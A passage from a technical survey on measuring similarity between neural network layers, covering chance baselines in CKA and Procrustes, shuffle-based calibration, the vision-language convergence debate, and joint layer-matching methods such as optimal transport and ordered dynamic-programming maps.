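
Kornblith and colleagues suggested this correction in an updated version of their 2019 paper, but researchers kept publishing uncorrected scores. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix of random numbers with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. The expected uncorrected CKA rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over that range, according to an approximation they quote, and would be above 0.99 if both matrices had 250,000 columns. Debiased CKA stayed near zero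 in all their comparisons.

Murphy and colleagues then compared two image networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with the brain activity of people looking at photographs. They had brain scans for 720 images and magnetic recordings for 1,854, and they repeated each comparison after shuffling the brain data. Ordinary CKA rose from the early layers to the late ones whether or not the brain responses were matched to the right images, so a search for the best layer would have chosen a late one even with shuffled data. For the magnetic recordings, ordinary CKA gave the same scores with real and shuffled data. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data and slightly positive for the real brain scans, but showed no similarity for the magnetic recordings.

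Even with a baseline of zero, a high score can arise by chance. In the four-picture example, debiased CKA is 0.99, higher than the uncorrected 0.85. The other two values it can take after a shuffle are −0.40 and −0.60, so the average is zero, but a third of the orders still give 0.99. Shi and colleagues give the standard deviation over shuffles as √(2/(n(n − 3))), which is 0.71 for four inputs, 0.03 for 50 and 0.0014 for 1,024. Debiased CKA is an easy way to deal with the baseline when there are a thousand inputs or more, but with 50 inputs a score of 0.05 could be noise.

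### Maps that fit noise

Procrustes distance and linear predictivity fit a map to the inputs, so they can show agreement between unrelated layers. With few inputs, the best rotation makes layers look closer than they are. Pospisil and colleagues report that this error is largest for layers that are far apart, which inflates the similarity of poor candidates more than that of good ones and narrows the gap between them. For two unrelated layers of p random units each, and n inputs with n much larger than p, the cosine of the Procrustes angle is about 0.85√(p/n) when it should be zero. Halving the error takes four times as many inputs, and a worst case constructed by Pospisil and colleagues shows that no faster improvement can be guaranteed for the usual estimate.

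The alternative estimator from Pospisil and colleagues estimates the sum of singular values in the Procrustes formula. If C is the matrix of covariances between the units of the two layers, this sum is the trace of the square root of CCᵀ. Nobody has a simple unbiased estimate of that square root, but unbiased estimates exist for the traces of CCᵀ, its square, its cube and so on. Pospisil and colleagues therefore approximate the square root by a polynomial and weight these estimates by its coefficients. A close approximation needs large coefficients, which magnify the noise, so the user sets a limit on the bias and accepts the resulting variance. The method also gives approximate confidence intervals. For noisy recordings, it uses two presentations of each input and compares responses across them, so that noise independent between presentations averages out.

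Least squares overfits in a way that we can calculate exactly. Suppose a layer of 768 units has to predict a target that is pure noise, and we fit the map on 1,000 inputs. After centering, the target is a point in a space of 999 dimensions. The predictions can reach any point in a 768-dimensional part of that space. Noise favours no direction, so on average a fraction

R² = p/(n − 1) = 768/999 = 0.77

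of its variance lies within reach. On new inputs the map explains nothing. If the units are normally distributed, R² there is about −3.3, since the fitted weights add a variance of their own.

A search that scores each candidate on the fitted inputs therefore tends to favour wide layers. Scoring on held-out inputs removes this advantage but can put wide layers at a disadvantage. For example, with the best weights, a layer of 768 units might explain 60% of a target's variance and a layer of 50 units might explain 50%. Fitting the weights by least squares to 1,000 inputs would give held-out scores of about −0.74 and 0.47, so the narrow layer would be chosen. With 10,000 inputs the scores would be about 0.57 and 0.50, and the wide layer would be chosen. A well-chosen ridge penalty makes the disadvantage much smaller but doesn't remove it. A held-out score measures how well weights fitted to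 the available inputs predict the target, which is less well than the best weights would.

The next table gives the approximate expected scores of two unrelated layers with 100 independent random units each.

| Measure | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Debiased CKA | 0 | 0 |
| RSA, Pearson or Spearman | 0 | 0 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Cosine of the Procrustes angle | 0.27 | 0.08 |
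| Least squares, R² on the fitted inputs | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Least squares, R² on new inputs | −0.11 | −0.01 |

Procrustes starts with the highest chance similarity and improves most slowly. It gives more weight to small components than CKA does, which is an advantage, but this also means that many small accidental correlations can add up in its score.

### The highest of many scores

Someone who searches a score grid reports a winner, and winners are partly lucky. To see how luck grows with the size of the grid, suppose there are M pairs of unrelated layers. Each has an expected score of μ, and the probability of exceeding it by t or more is at most exp(−t²/(2σ²)), where σ describes the spread. The highest score exceeds μ + t only if at least one of the M scores does, so

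P(highest ≥ μ + t) ≤ M · exp(−t²/(2σ²)).

Up to t = σ√(2 ln M) the right-hand side is 1 or more and tells us nothing. Beyond that point it drops quickly. Adding up the probabilities over all t, with 1 in place of the bound wherever the bound is larger, gives

expected highest score ≤ μ + σ√(2 ln M) + σ/√(2 ln M).

Gröger and colleagues derive a bound of this form to show that deeper networks can look more similar just because they have more layer pairs to search. The bound doesn't require the scores to be independent. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so real grids behave as if they had fewer pairs.

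The bound grows slowly with the number of pairs, from 3.5σ above μ for two 12-layer networks (144 pairs) to 4.4σ above μ for two 80-layer networks (6,400 pairs). Its effect on the score depends on σ. If we take the standard deviation of debiased CKA for σ, searching 6,400 pairs adds at most about 0.006 to the score with 1,024 inputs, but 0.13 with 50. The number of pairs is therefore a serious concern only in experiments with few inputs.

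The bound assumes that all pairs have the same μ. With ordinary CKA, μ varies between pairs, and the search tends to select the pair with the highest baseline. This can raise the selected pair's score by far more than 0.006.

### Shuffling the inputs of a whole network

Gröger and colleagues correct for the baseline and the search together, with a procedure that works for any measure:

1. Compute the score grid and record its highest score.
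2. Shuffle the inputs of network B, using the same order for all its layers.
3. Compute the whole grid again and record its highest score, wherever in the grid it falls.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times.
5. Put the original score and the shuffled ones in order, and find the threshold τ that 5% of them exceed. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of the 201 values.
6. If the original score s is above τ, report (s − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise report 0.

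If the original score is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, the calibrated score is 0.20. A perfect score stays at 1. The procedure also gives a p-value, which is the share of the 201 values that are at least as high as the original score.

Step 3 has to repeat the search in each shuffle because the researcher searched the original grid. Shuffling only the highest-scoring pair would compare the best of many scores with typical scores. Among 144 independent pairs of unrelated layers, at least one would pass such a test at the 5% level more than 99.9% of the time. Taking the maximum inside each shuffle compares the original maximum with other maxima. If the networks are unrelated, the original order is one more random order, so its maximum has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold.

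Using the same shuffled order for all of B's layers preserves the relations between them, so near-copies in the original grid remain near-copies in the shuffled ones. In simulations with up to 128 random layers per network, calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave higher scores to deeper networks, whereas calibrating the maximum itself did not.

Shuffling the inputs adds little computation for most measures, because it only rearranges the rows and columns of a Gram matrix and doesn't require running the networks again. Gröger and colleagues report that 200 shuffles with linear CKA take 20 milliseconds per pair of layers. Procrustes and CCA take longer because each shuffle needs a new decomposition.

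The shuffling procedure assumes that any order of the inputs would be equally likely if the networks were unrelated. Frames from the same video or several photographs of one object break this assumption, so the researcher has to shuffle inputs within each group or exchange whole groups.

To test one layer's best match, we can apply the procedure to the highest score in that layer's row instead of the highest in the grid. For A3, this would test whether 0.78 is higher than the best score in its row would be by chance. It wouldn't test whether B2 is a better match than B3, because shuffling destroys every relation between the networks, so a low p-value shows only that some relation exists.

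### Do vision and language models converge?

Tests of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis usually rely on the highest score in each model pair's grid of layer scores. Gröger and colleagues applied their procedure to 204 pairs, pairing each of 17 vision models with each of 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The inputs were 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models, before and after calibration.

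| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that better models agree more on which inputs are neighbours, but that there is little evidence that the overall arrangement of inputs converges. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student. RBF CKA with a very narrow bandwidth, which depends on the exact distances between close neighbours, showed no agreement beyond chance. So the models seem to agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close they are. A comparison of video and language models showed the same contrast between CKA and mKNN.

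All 204 pairs were still more similar than expected by chance on both kinds of measure. The dispute is about whether similarity rises with capability. A correlation of 0.45 is much weaker than 0.86, but it isn't zero.

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues replied that the trend can disappear because calibration is applied to the maximum over layer pairs. With mKNN, every pair of layers has the same baseline, so the threshold barely changes between models. With CKA, the threshold follows the pair with the highest baseline, which involves the layers with the highest effective dimensionality. If that baseline grows with model size as fast as the observed maximum, calibration removes the trend.

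They tested this on four families of language models, compared with the same 17 vision models on 1,024 image-caption pairs. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA score, averaged over the vision models. They also calculated it for two layer pairs fixed in advance, one in the middle of both networks and one at the end.

| Family | Highest score, raw | Highest score, calibrated | Middle layers, calibrated | Last layers, calibrated |
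|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

For LLaMA-1, calibration reverses the trend in the maximum, while the trends at fixed layers stay strongly positive. The maximum's trend reverses because the threshold rose by 0.033 from the 7-billion-parameter model to the 30-billion one, while the observed maximum rose by only 0.014. In Pythia, the observed maximum grew faster than the threshold, so the trend remained after calibration.

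The objection applies most clearly to BLOOMZ. Its highest baselines mostly came from the first two layers of the language model, but most of the winning layer pairs came from the last tenth of the network. Calibration therefore subtracted a chance level set by other layers. When Shi and colleagues subtracted the winning pair's own threshold instead, the trend was 0.76.

LLaMA-1 is a weaker case, although its numbers are more striking. The highest baselines and the highest-scoring pairs were both late in the network, so the chance level of the highest-scoring pair was rising too. Shi and colleagues had predicted that calibrating each pair before taking the maximum would preserve the trend, but the calibrated trend was −0.88. Debiased CKA, which has no baseline to subtract, gave a trend of −0.38 for the maximum even without calibration. For this family, the rise in the raw maximum may have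 been due to chance, as Gröger and colleagues would say.

In this test, the reply also covers only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA. Three sizes have six possible orders, so no trend across them can have a p-value below 1/6. For Pythia, Shi and colleagues recorded a prediction in advance that calibration would lower the trend by at least 0.10, but it fell by only 0.034. They also had trouble reproducing the effect they set out to explain. Over 187 pairs, their version of the correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.40 for CKA and stayed at 0.51 for mKNN, and the difference between the two changes was not clearly above zero.

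The most puzzling disagreement is about debiased CKA. Gröger and colleagues report that calibration reduced its correlation from 0.65 to −0.01, whereas Shi and colleagues found 0.37 before calibration and 0.36 after. We would expect the second result, because with 1,024 inputs the threshold for debiased CKA should be tiny. The first is hard to explain as the removal of a chance baseline, and neither paper explains it.

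The two papers also differ on what drives the inflation. Gröger and colleagues attribute it to the number of units and the number of layer pairs. Shi and colleagues have the better evidence on the number of layer pairs. Across 136 pairs of models, the average highest score after shuffling was only 0.00006 above the highest baseline of any single layer pair. With this many inputs, then, the inflation depends heavily on which layers the search covers and hardly at all on how many. Gröger and colleagues tested the effect of the number of units within two families of vision models and found that the threshold rose with width, with a correlation of 0.88. This is compatible with the formula for expected CKA if wider models also have a higher effective dimensionality.

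Both papers agree that raw CKA maxima from different models aren't comparable. In both, the evidence for growing agreement on neighbours holds up after calibration. The positive trends at fixed layers are a good reason not to conclude that global convergence has disappeared, but they don't establish it, because they come from few models and depend on preprocessing. For their main results, Shi and colleagues clip extreme activations before scaling each response to length 1. Without the clipping, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layers reversed to −1.00 for CKA, and to −0.92 even for mKNN. A more decisive test would use debiased CKA at layers chosen in advance, on model families with many sizes, with and without clipping.

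### Near-ties

We can't use calibration to decide whether A3 matches B2 or B3, because both scores could be far above chance and still differ by only 0.02. We need to know how much that difference would vary with a different set of inputs.

If the true margin is 0.02 and its estimate has roughly normal errors with a standard error of 0.03, B3 would score higher about a quarter of the time. With a standard error of 0.01, it would do so about one time in 44. The standard errors of the two separate scores are a poor guide to the uncertainty of the margin, because the same inputs affect both scores. If each score has a standard error of 0.04 and the errors correlate at 0.9, the standard error of the margin is only 0.018. A2's match with B2 has a margin of 0.14 over B3, so it is unlikely to be reversed by errors of any of these sizes. A1's margin over its second choice is 0.02, the same as A3's.

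Near-ties also make the winning score too high. If ten candidate layers all have a true score of 0.70, with independent errors of 0.02, the best of them will score 0.73 on average. This happens even when the measure is sound. Cross-validated regression has the same problem if the researcher uses the held-out scores to choose the layer and then reports the highest of them.

The bootstrap, which resamples the inputs with replacement, estimates such errors badly here. An input drawn twice is at distance zero from its copy in both networks, so the copies count as perfect agreement. Drawing smaller subsets without replacement avoids this problem.

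### Choosing on one half, scoring on the other

Splitting the inputs deals with selection and instability at once:

1. Divide the inputs at random into two halves, keeping related inputs, such as frames of one video, in the same half.
2. On the first half, compute the score grid and choose the best match for each source layer. If the measure fits a map, fit it and choose its ridge penalty within this half too.
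3. On the second half, score only the chosen pairs. For a regression, use the map from the first half without refitting it.
4. Repeat with many random splits.
5. Report the average score from the second halves, and how often each target layer won.

Lucky errors in the half used to choose the layer don't inflate the average from step 5. In the example of ten equal candidates, that average would be 0.70, though estimates from each half would have larger errors than estimates from all the inputs.

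After the inputs are split, the chance baseline still inflates ordinary CKA in both halves, and by more than before, because the baseline rises as the number of inputs falls. Debiased CKA or RSA is a better choice for split data. With mKNN, halving the inputs at the same k changes the scale of the comparison, so k should be halved too.

For A3, B2 might win in 58 of 100 splits, B3 in 35 and B4 in 7. "A3 matches B2" would then be too strong a conclusion, and "A3 matches B2 or B3" would be safer. B2 and B3 are at relative depths of 0.33 and 0.67, so the uncertainty covers a third of the network. The shares aren't probabilities that each layer is the right one, because the splits overlap and each uses only half the data. The full set would probably give a steadier choice.

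A researcher can report this range for each source layer alongside the layer map. If the two best-matching layers are far apart, listing both is better than giving a range, because the layers between them may match poorly.

We can use the same splits to test whether A3 matches a later layer than A2, by counting the splits in which it does. This accounts for errors that shift both matches together, which separate ranges for A2 and A3 would miss.

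## Matching all layers jointly

The best-match procedure chooses a partner for each source layer independently, and on the invented score grid it matched all three layers of A to B2. Joint methods choose all the matches at once, under a rule that sets how much each layer can be used. Here is the grid again, with the entries that the strictest rule selects in bold.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
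| A1 | **0.80** | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| A2 | 0.62 | **0.84** | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| A3 | 0.45 | 0.78 | **0.76** | 0.74 |

### One-to-one assignment

Under the strictest rule, no two layers of A can share a partner. That leaves 4 · 3 · 2 = 24 possible maps, and the one in bold has the highest total, 2.40, or 0.80 per layer. The best matches averaged 0.813, so giving every layer its own partner lowers the average by only 0.013. A1's best match is B2, but the map pairs B2 with A2 because the total with A1 on B2 is at most 2.26.

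Real networks have far too many possible maps to list, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one quickly. Near-ties are still a problem. Moving A3 from B3 to B4 lowers the total by only 0.02, so a different set of inputs could easily change A3's partner. One-to-one assignment also leaves B4 without a partner, so it gives no information about that layer. With 12 layers in one network and 40 in the other, 28 layers would be unmatched.

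### Transport with equal layer weights

Optimal transport lets layers share partners but fixes how much of each layer the plan must use. Each network has a total weight of 1, divided equally among its layers, so a layer of A has 4/12 and a layer of B has 3/12. A transport plan T says how much weight goes from each layer of A to each layer of B. The best plan maximizes the sum of Tᵢⱼ · Sᵢⱼ over the grid. In twelfths, it is:

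| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

The plan's score is 0.773. We can check that no plan does better by assigning the values 0, 0.02 and 0.08 to A's layers and 0.80, 0.82, 0.68 and 0.66 to B's. No entry in the grid exceeds the sum of its row's value and its column's value, so no plan can score more than the sum of all seven values, each weighted by its layer's total, which is 0.10/3 + 2.96/4 = 0.773. The plan reaches this bound because it only uses entries that equal the sum of their two values.

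The fixed totals prevent all the matches from going to one layer. If every layer of A scored 0.10 higher with B2, every plan's score would rise by 0.025, because every plan puts exactly 3/12 of the weight on B2. The best plan would stay the same. A layer's general tendency to score highly can lead many layers to match it in a best-match search, but it doesn't affect which plan is best here.

Transport also gives a single score for the two networks, which is the same in both directions if the measure is symmetric. If the grid contains distances that obey the triangle inequality, the lowest transport cost obeys it too. To see this, take the best plan T from A to B and the best plan T′ from B to C, and send A's weight to C by way of B:

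Uᵢₖ = M Σⱼ TᵢⱼT′ⱼₖ,

where M is the number of layers in B. U has the right totals, and by the triangle inequality for layers it costs no more than T and T′ together. In the earlier example of three networks, where Q contained the only layer of P and the only layer of R, the mean of best matches put P and R 60° apart but each only 15° from Q. The transport distances are 30°, 30° and 60°, which satisfy the inequality.

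However, equal weights assume that every layer matters equally, and the score depends heavily on this assumption. Adding three extra copies of B4 lowers the transport score from 0.773 to 0.692, because more than half of A's weight must now go to B4 and its copies. The same change lowers the mean best match from B only from 0.785 to 0.766. Networks with long runs of nearly identical layers could therefore score much lower without computing anything different.

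The depths alone also determine much of the plan's form. If both networks have the same number of layers, some one-to-one plan is always optimal, because the score is linear in the plan and so reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of allowed plans. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, these corners are exactly the one-to-one plans. If the depths differ, at least some layers must split their weight, whatever the activations look like. With 12 and 40 layers, each layer of the shallower network has a weight of 1/12 and each layer of the deeper one can take only 1/40, so every shallow layer must spread its weight over at least four deep layers, and the activations determine which ones.

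Transport also does not account for layers that complement each other. In the earlier example, layer 6 of A contained features f and g, and B had f in layer 9 and g in layer 20. Layer 6 had a CKA of 0.50 with each of those layers. Layers 9 and 20 together contain everything in layer 6, but dividing layer 6 between them still scores 0.50, because a plan's score is an average of scores for single pairs.

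### Keeping the layers in order

Neither assignment nor transport uses the order of the layers. If we shuffle B's columns, the plan's columns shuffle with them and the score stays the same. The plan above is ordered because of the scores in this grid. For any two layers of A and any two of B, matching the earlier layers with each other and the later layers with each other gives a total score at least as high as the crossed matches. Whenever that holds, some ordered plan is optimal, even if several layers share the same best match.

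Researchers who merge models, meaning that they combine the weights of two trained networks into one, can't leave order to chance, because the merged network has to run its layers in sequence. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On Cross-Layer Alignment for Model Fusion of Heterogeneous Neural Networks*, therefore require each layer of the shallower network to match a later layer than the one before it did. They find the best such map by dynamic programming, which builds the solution from smaller ones. Let F(i, j) be the highest total for matching the first i layers of A within the first j layers of B. Then

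F(i, j) = max{F(i, j − 1), F(i − 1, j − 1) + Sᵢⱼ}.

The first option leaves Bj unmatched, and the second matches it to Ai. For the invented grid:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| A2 | – | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| A3 | – | – | 2.40 | 2.40 |

We read off the map starting from the bottom right corner. The total was already 2.40 at B3, so B4 is unmatched and A3 goes with B3. The same reasoning matches A2 with B2 and A1 with B1. For networks with m and n layers, where n is the smaller number, the whole procedure takes time proportional to mn, compared with mn² for the Hungarian algorithm.

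The ordered map is the same as the one-to-one assignment here, so requiring order doesn't change the total. Comparing the two totals is a useful check on real grids. An ordered map isn't by itself evidence that two networks go through similar stages in the same order, because the method can only return ordered maps.

Nguyen and colleagues also fix the first and last pairs, because they say the first and last hidden layers usually matter most to performance. On the invented grid, this moves A3 to B4 and lowers the total to 2.38. Their pseudocode fills in the table as if the first pair were free and overrides that pair afterwards, so it can return middle matches that aren't the best once the first pair is fixed. Setting the whole first row of the table to A1's score with B1 would correct this.

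Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Heterogeneous Model Merging*, divide all the layers of the deeper network into consecutive runs, one for each layer of the shallower network. One version maximizes the similarity between each layer of the shallower network and the last layer of its run, and another maximizes the sum of the similarities over the whole run. On the invented grid, the second version matches A1 to B1, A2 to B2, and A3 to both B3 and B4. The best-match search from B to A gives the same map here.

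They tested the maps by merging networks trained on different halves of a dataset's classes and measuring accuracy on all the classes. Merging a 26-layer and a 50-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 gave 55.8% with the first version and 56.0% with the second, while merging networks of equal depth gave 55.5%. For VGG networks with 13 and 19 layers on CIFAR-10, the same three accuracies were 70.2%, 70.4% and 73.2%. The maps are evidently good enough for merging, but the two versions' results are so close that merged accuracy seems to be an insensitive test of a layer map. The results also don't include pairing layers by relative depth, the obvious alternative.

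A third method can leave layers unmatched in both networks. Bhattacharya, Kalsariya and Manwani (2026), in *Training-Free Cross-Architecture Merging for Graph Neural Networks*, trace a path through the grid from the first pair of layers to the last. A diagonal step matches two layers. A horizontal or vertical step skips one layer and incurs a penalty that grows with the difference between the two layers' relative depths. In their formula, each step also adds the similarity of the pair it lands on, whether or not that pair is matched. A horizontal and a vertical step together reach the same pair as one diagonal step but add the similarity of an extra pair, so the highest-scoring path avoids matching layers unless the penalty outweighs that extra similarity. Their networks have only two or three layers, so the experiments provide little evidence of how the method would work on deep ones.

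### Soft matching of units

All these methods start from a finished score grid. Shah and Khosla fill the grid by solving another transport problem, this time between units. They take it from *Soft Matching Distance*, which compares it to shipping goods between warehouses. If one layer has p units and the other q, then p warehouses each hold 1/p of the goods, and q warehouses each need 1/q. Shipping between similar units is cheap, and the distance between the layers comes from the cost of the cheapest plan.

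For layers of equal width, the cheapest plan matches units one to one. Otherwise some units must divide their weight. We can also maximize the average correlation between matched units instead of minimizing a cost. In the four-picture example from the discussion of CKA, the correlations between units are:

| | B's first unit | B's second unit | B's third unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's first unit | 0.98 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
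| A's second unit | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

Each of A's units has a weight of 3/6 and each of B's has 2/6. The best plan sends 2/6 from A's first unit to B's first and 2/6 from A's second unit to B's second. The remaining 1/6 from each of A's units has to go to B's third unit, which correlates negatively with both. The score is 0.42, although two of B's three units have good matches in A.

Matching every unit to its most correlated partner would avoid these poor matches, but *Soft Matching Distance* shows that it makes wide layers look too similar to other layers. Suppose two layers have no units in common, and a third, twice as wide, contains all the units of both. Matching each narrow layer's units to their best partners in the wide layer gives a perfect similarity score for both narrow layers. Soft matching gives each narrow layer a score of 0.5 with the wide one, because half the wide layer's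 units have no good partner in it.

Soft matching is sensitive to rotation, unlike RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance. *Soft Matching Distance* uses this to test whether networks learn the same individual units or only the same geometry. Gradually rotating one layer lowered its soft matching score with the corresponding layer of another convolutional network, even when the two networks had different architectures or training data. Units in these networks therefore correspond better than they would if each network's axes were arbitrary.

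### Multi-level optimal transport

Shah and Khosla combine the two transport problems. They first posted the method as hierarchical optimal transport and later renamed it multi-level optimal transport. Matching layers by transport wasn't new. *BERT-EMD* (2020) used it to decide which layers of a large language model should teach which layers of a smaller one. What Shah and Khosla add is the matching of units and a test of how well one network's activations can be reconstructed from the other's. For networks with L and M layers, the procedure is:

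1. For each pair of layers, find the soft matching Q of their units that minimizes the average of 1 − r, where r is the correlation between two units. Enter that minimum in a cost grid.
2. Find the layer plan T with the lowest total cost, with row totals of 1/L and column totals of 1/M.
3. Predict each source layer by translating every target layer through its unit matching and averaging the results with the plan's weights: X̂ᵢ = L Σⱼ TᵢⱼYⱼQᵢⱼᵀ.
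4. On the 20% of inputs not used for fitting, correlate each unit's predicted and actual responses.
5. Average over the units in each layer, then over layers.

Only step 2 is joint, because the unit matching for one pair of layers doesn't depend on any other pair. The first step is therefore the same as for a best-match search with soft matching. Reversing the comparison transposes the plan and leaves its objective value unchanged, but it can change the final score, because reconstructing A from B is a different task from reconstructing B from A.

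Since a transformer's residual stream has no preferred axes, Shah and Khosla also test a version that rotates each source layer before matching its units. It alternates between finding the best unit matching for a fixed rotation and solving a Procrustes problem to find the best rotation for a fixed matching. They score each pair of layers by the squared error that remains.

Matching units takes most of the computing time. For two layers of n units, the time is proportional to n³ log n, so doubling the width makes matching more than eight times slower. Comparing a 12-layer network with a 40-layer one requires 480 such matchings. The rotated version was too slow to run in full on language models and brain scans. Sampling units may help. Rotated matching between two language models still had a reconstruction score of nearly 0.5 when it used only 10% of the larger model's units.

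### Language models

Shah and Khosla compared six pairs of language models. "Joint" is their method without rotation, and "best match" uses the single target layer with the lowest unit-matching cost. "Shuffled" randomly reassigns the rows of the joint plan to different source layers, and "top layer" keeps only the target layer with the most weight in the joint plan.

| Models | Joint | Shuffled | Top layer | Best match |
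|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-3.2 3B | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.502 | 0.505 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.467 | 0.477 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Llama-3.2 1B | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.511 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Llama-3.2 3B | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.498 | 0.524 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.432 | 0.411 | 0.345 | 0.380 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.383 | 0.374 | 0.338 | 0.346 |

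Joint matching beats best matching in all six pairs, by 0.032 on average. Shah and Khosla attribute this to its global consistency and its ability to recover features spread over several layers. The other two columns suggest that part of the gain comes simply from combining several layers. The shuffled plan assigns target layers to the wrong source layers, yet it beats the best match in four of the six pairs and by 0.010 on average. When each source layer uses only the top layer from its joint plan, the result is worse than the best match in all six pairs, so the gain doesn't come from finding better single partners.

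Combining layers helps even when they contain the same information, because averaging cancels errors. If two predictions each correlate at 0.50 with a unit and at 0.80 with each other, their average correlates at 0.53 with the unit, which is about the size of the gain in the table. Averaging can also recover a feature that is split across layers. In the example with f and g, layer 9 alone predicts f perfectly and g not at all, for a score of 0.50, and averaging in layer 20 raises the score to 0.71. The reconstruction scores can't separate these two effects. A fairer baseline would average the two or three best-matching layers for each source layer. The joint plan beats its own shuffled version in all six pairs, by 0.022 on average, so it matters which layers go together, though not very much for reconstruction.

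Linear regression reconstructs the same models much better, with scores from 0.694 to 0.848 when each source layer is matched to its single best layer. It can use any weighted sum of units, including negative weights, whereas soft matching can only average similar units. However, Shah and Khosla report that regression's layer maps had no clear structure. A high reconstruction score is weak evidence for a layer map, since a more flexible map between units can raise the score far more than a better choice of layers.

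### The visual cortex

The brain scans are a cleaner test, because one person's V1 should match another's. All four people have the same seven regions, so the joint plan has to be one-to-one, with no averaging over regions. In all six pairs of people, the plan matched every region to its counterpart. There are 5,040 possible one-to-one plans, so this is very unlikely to be luck. Best matching came close but made at least one mistake in every pair.

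The reconstruction scores don't reflect this success. They were 0.197 to 0.244 for joint matching and 0.199 to 0.245 for best matching, which was ahead by up to 0.003 in five pairs and level in the sixth. Best matching should do at least as well because it can use a neighbouring region that predicts slightly better. The shuffled plans scored only 0.109 to 0.135, so the choice of region matters a great deal for brains, unlike for language models.

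Shah and Khosla also pooled all the regions and matched voxels without regard to region. This scored 0.158 to 0.184, below joint matching in every pair. When any voxel can match any other, noise has more chances to produce a false match. Region boundaries we already trust are therefore useful, at least with 1,000 images and noisy voxels.

The method worked less well for comparisons between the cortex and vision transformers. Without rotation, the reconstruction scores were about 0.05 to 0.14. For the largest transformer, DINOv2 Giant, the shuffled plan beat the joint plan in all four people, so the fitted layer plan did not improve reconstruction. With rotation, the joint scores rose to between 0.12 and 0.21, but Shah and Khosla describe the layer correspondences as inconsistent.

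### Vision transformers

Between vision transformers, joint matching without rotation beat best matching in only five of ten pairs. Its worst result was for ViT-MAE Base and ViT-MAE Huge, where it scored 0.149 and best matching scored 0.417. Best matching probably found one layer of Huge whose units fit reasonably well, while joint matching had to use every layer.

With rotation, the joint plan won all ten comparisons. The result for Base and Huge reversed, with the joint plan scoring 0.788 against 0.571. The average advantage was 0.26, eight times as large as for language models. Keeping only the plan's top layer lowers the score by just 0.02, so the advantage here comes from choosing better layers rather than from averaging over them.

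This casts doubt on the baseline, best matching, which picks the layer with the lowest squared error on the fitting inputs. If it does so much worse than the joint plan while using the same cost grid, squared error must be a poor predictor of the correlation on new inputs. For ViT-MAE Base and DINOv2 Large, allowing rotation lowered the best match's score from 0.624 to 0.283, although rotation can only improve the fit to any given layer. The likely cause is activation size, which affects squared error but not correlation and may also be why the rotated best matches concentrated on one layer. If a target layer's size adds roughly the same amount to every cost in its column, the fixed totals in the joint plan cancel it, as they cancelled the extra 0.10 for B2.

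So the joint plan's advantage may come largely from correcting a flaw in the cost grid. Scaling every layer to the same size, or choosing the best match by correlation on a separate set of inputs, would show how much of the advantage is left.

### Does the joint plan recover the order of layers?

Shah and Khosla never tell the method which layers come first, so an ordered plan is evidence about the networks. They measure order with a hierarchy score, the same one as for best matches but weighted by the plan. If rᵢ and cⱼ are the relative depths of the two layers, it is

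H = 1 − Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ|rᵢ − cⱼ|.

The joint plan for the invented grid scores 0.89, the one-to-one assignment 0.83 and the best matches from A 0.61.

A plan that matches every layer equally with every other contains no information about layer order. With many layers, it still scores about 0.67, the same as random matching, because two random points between 0 and 1 are a third apart on average. Best matching can score lower if many layers match the same end layer, which a joint plan prevents by fixing each layer's total. Some of the joint plan's improvement over best matching therefore comes from this constraint, so its score should be compared with 0.67.

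| Comparison | Joint | Joint with rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Six pairs of language models | 0.83 to 0.96 | – |
| Ten pairs of vision transformers | 0.60 to 1.00 | 0.83 to 0.95 |
| Six pairs of people | 1.00 | – |

The language models score well above 0.67, which agrees with the other evidence that they share an order. Among the vision transformers, without rotation, ViT-MAE Base scores 0.60 with DINOv2 Giant, which is below 0.67, and 0.68 with ViT-MAE Huge, just above it. Rotation raises these scores to 0.91 and 0.83. But it lowers the score in six of the other eight pairs, from 1.00 to 0.85 in one case, so Shah and Khosla overstate its benefit in saying it consistently gives cleaner correspondences. Rotation seems to help when matching single units fails, but it seems to blur the order slightly when that matching already works.

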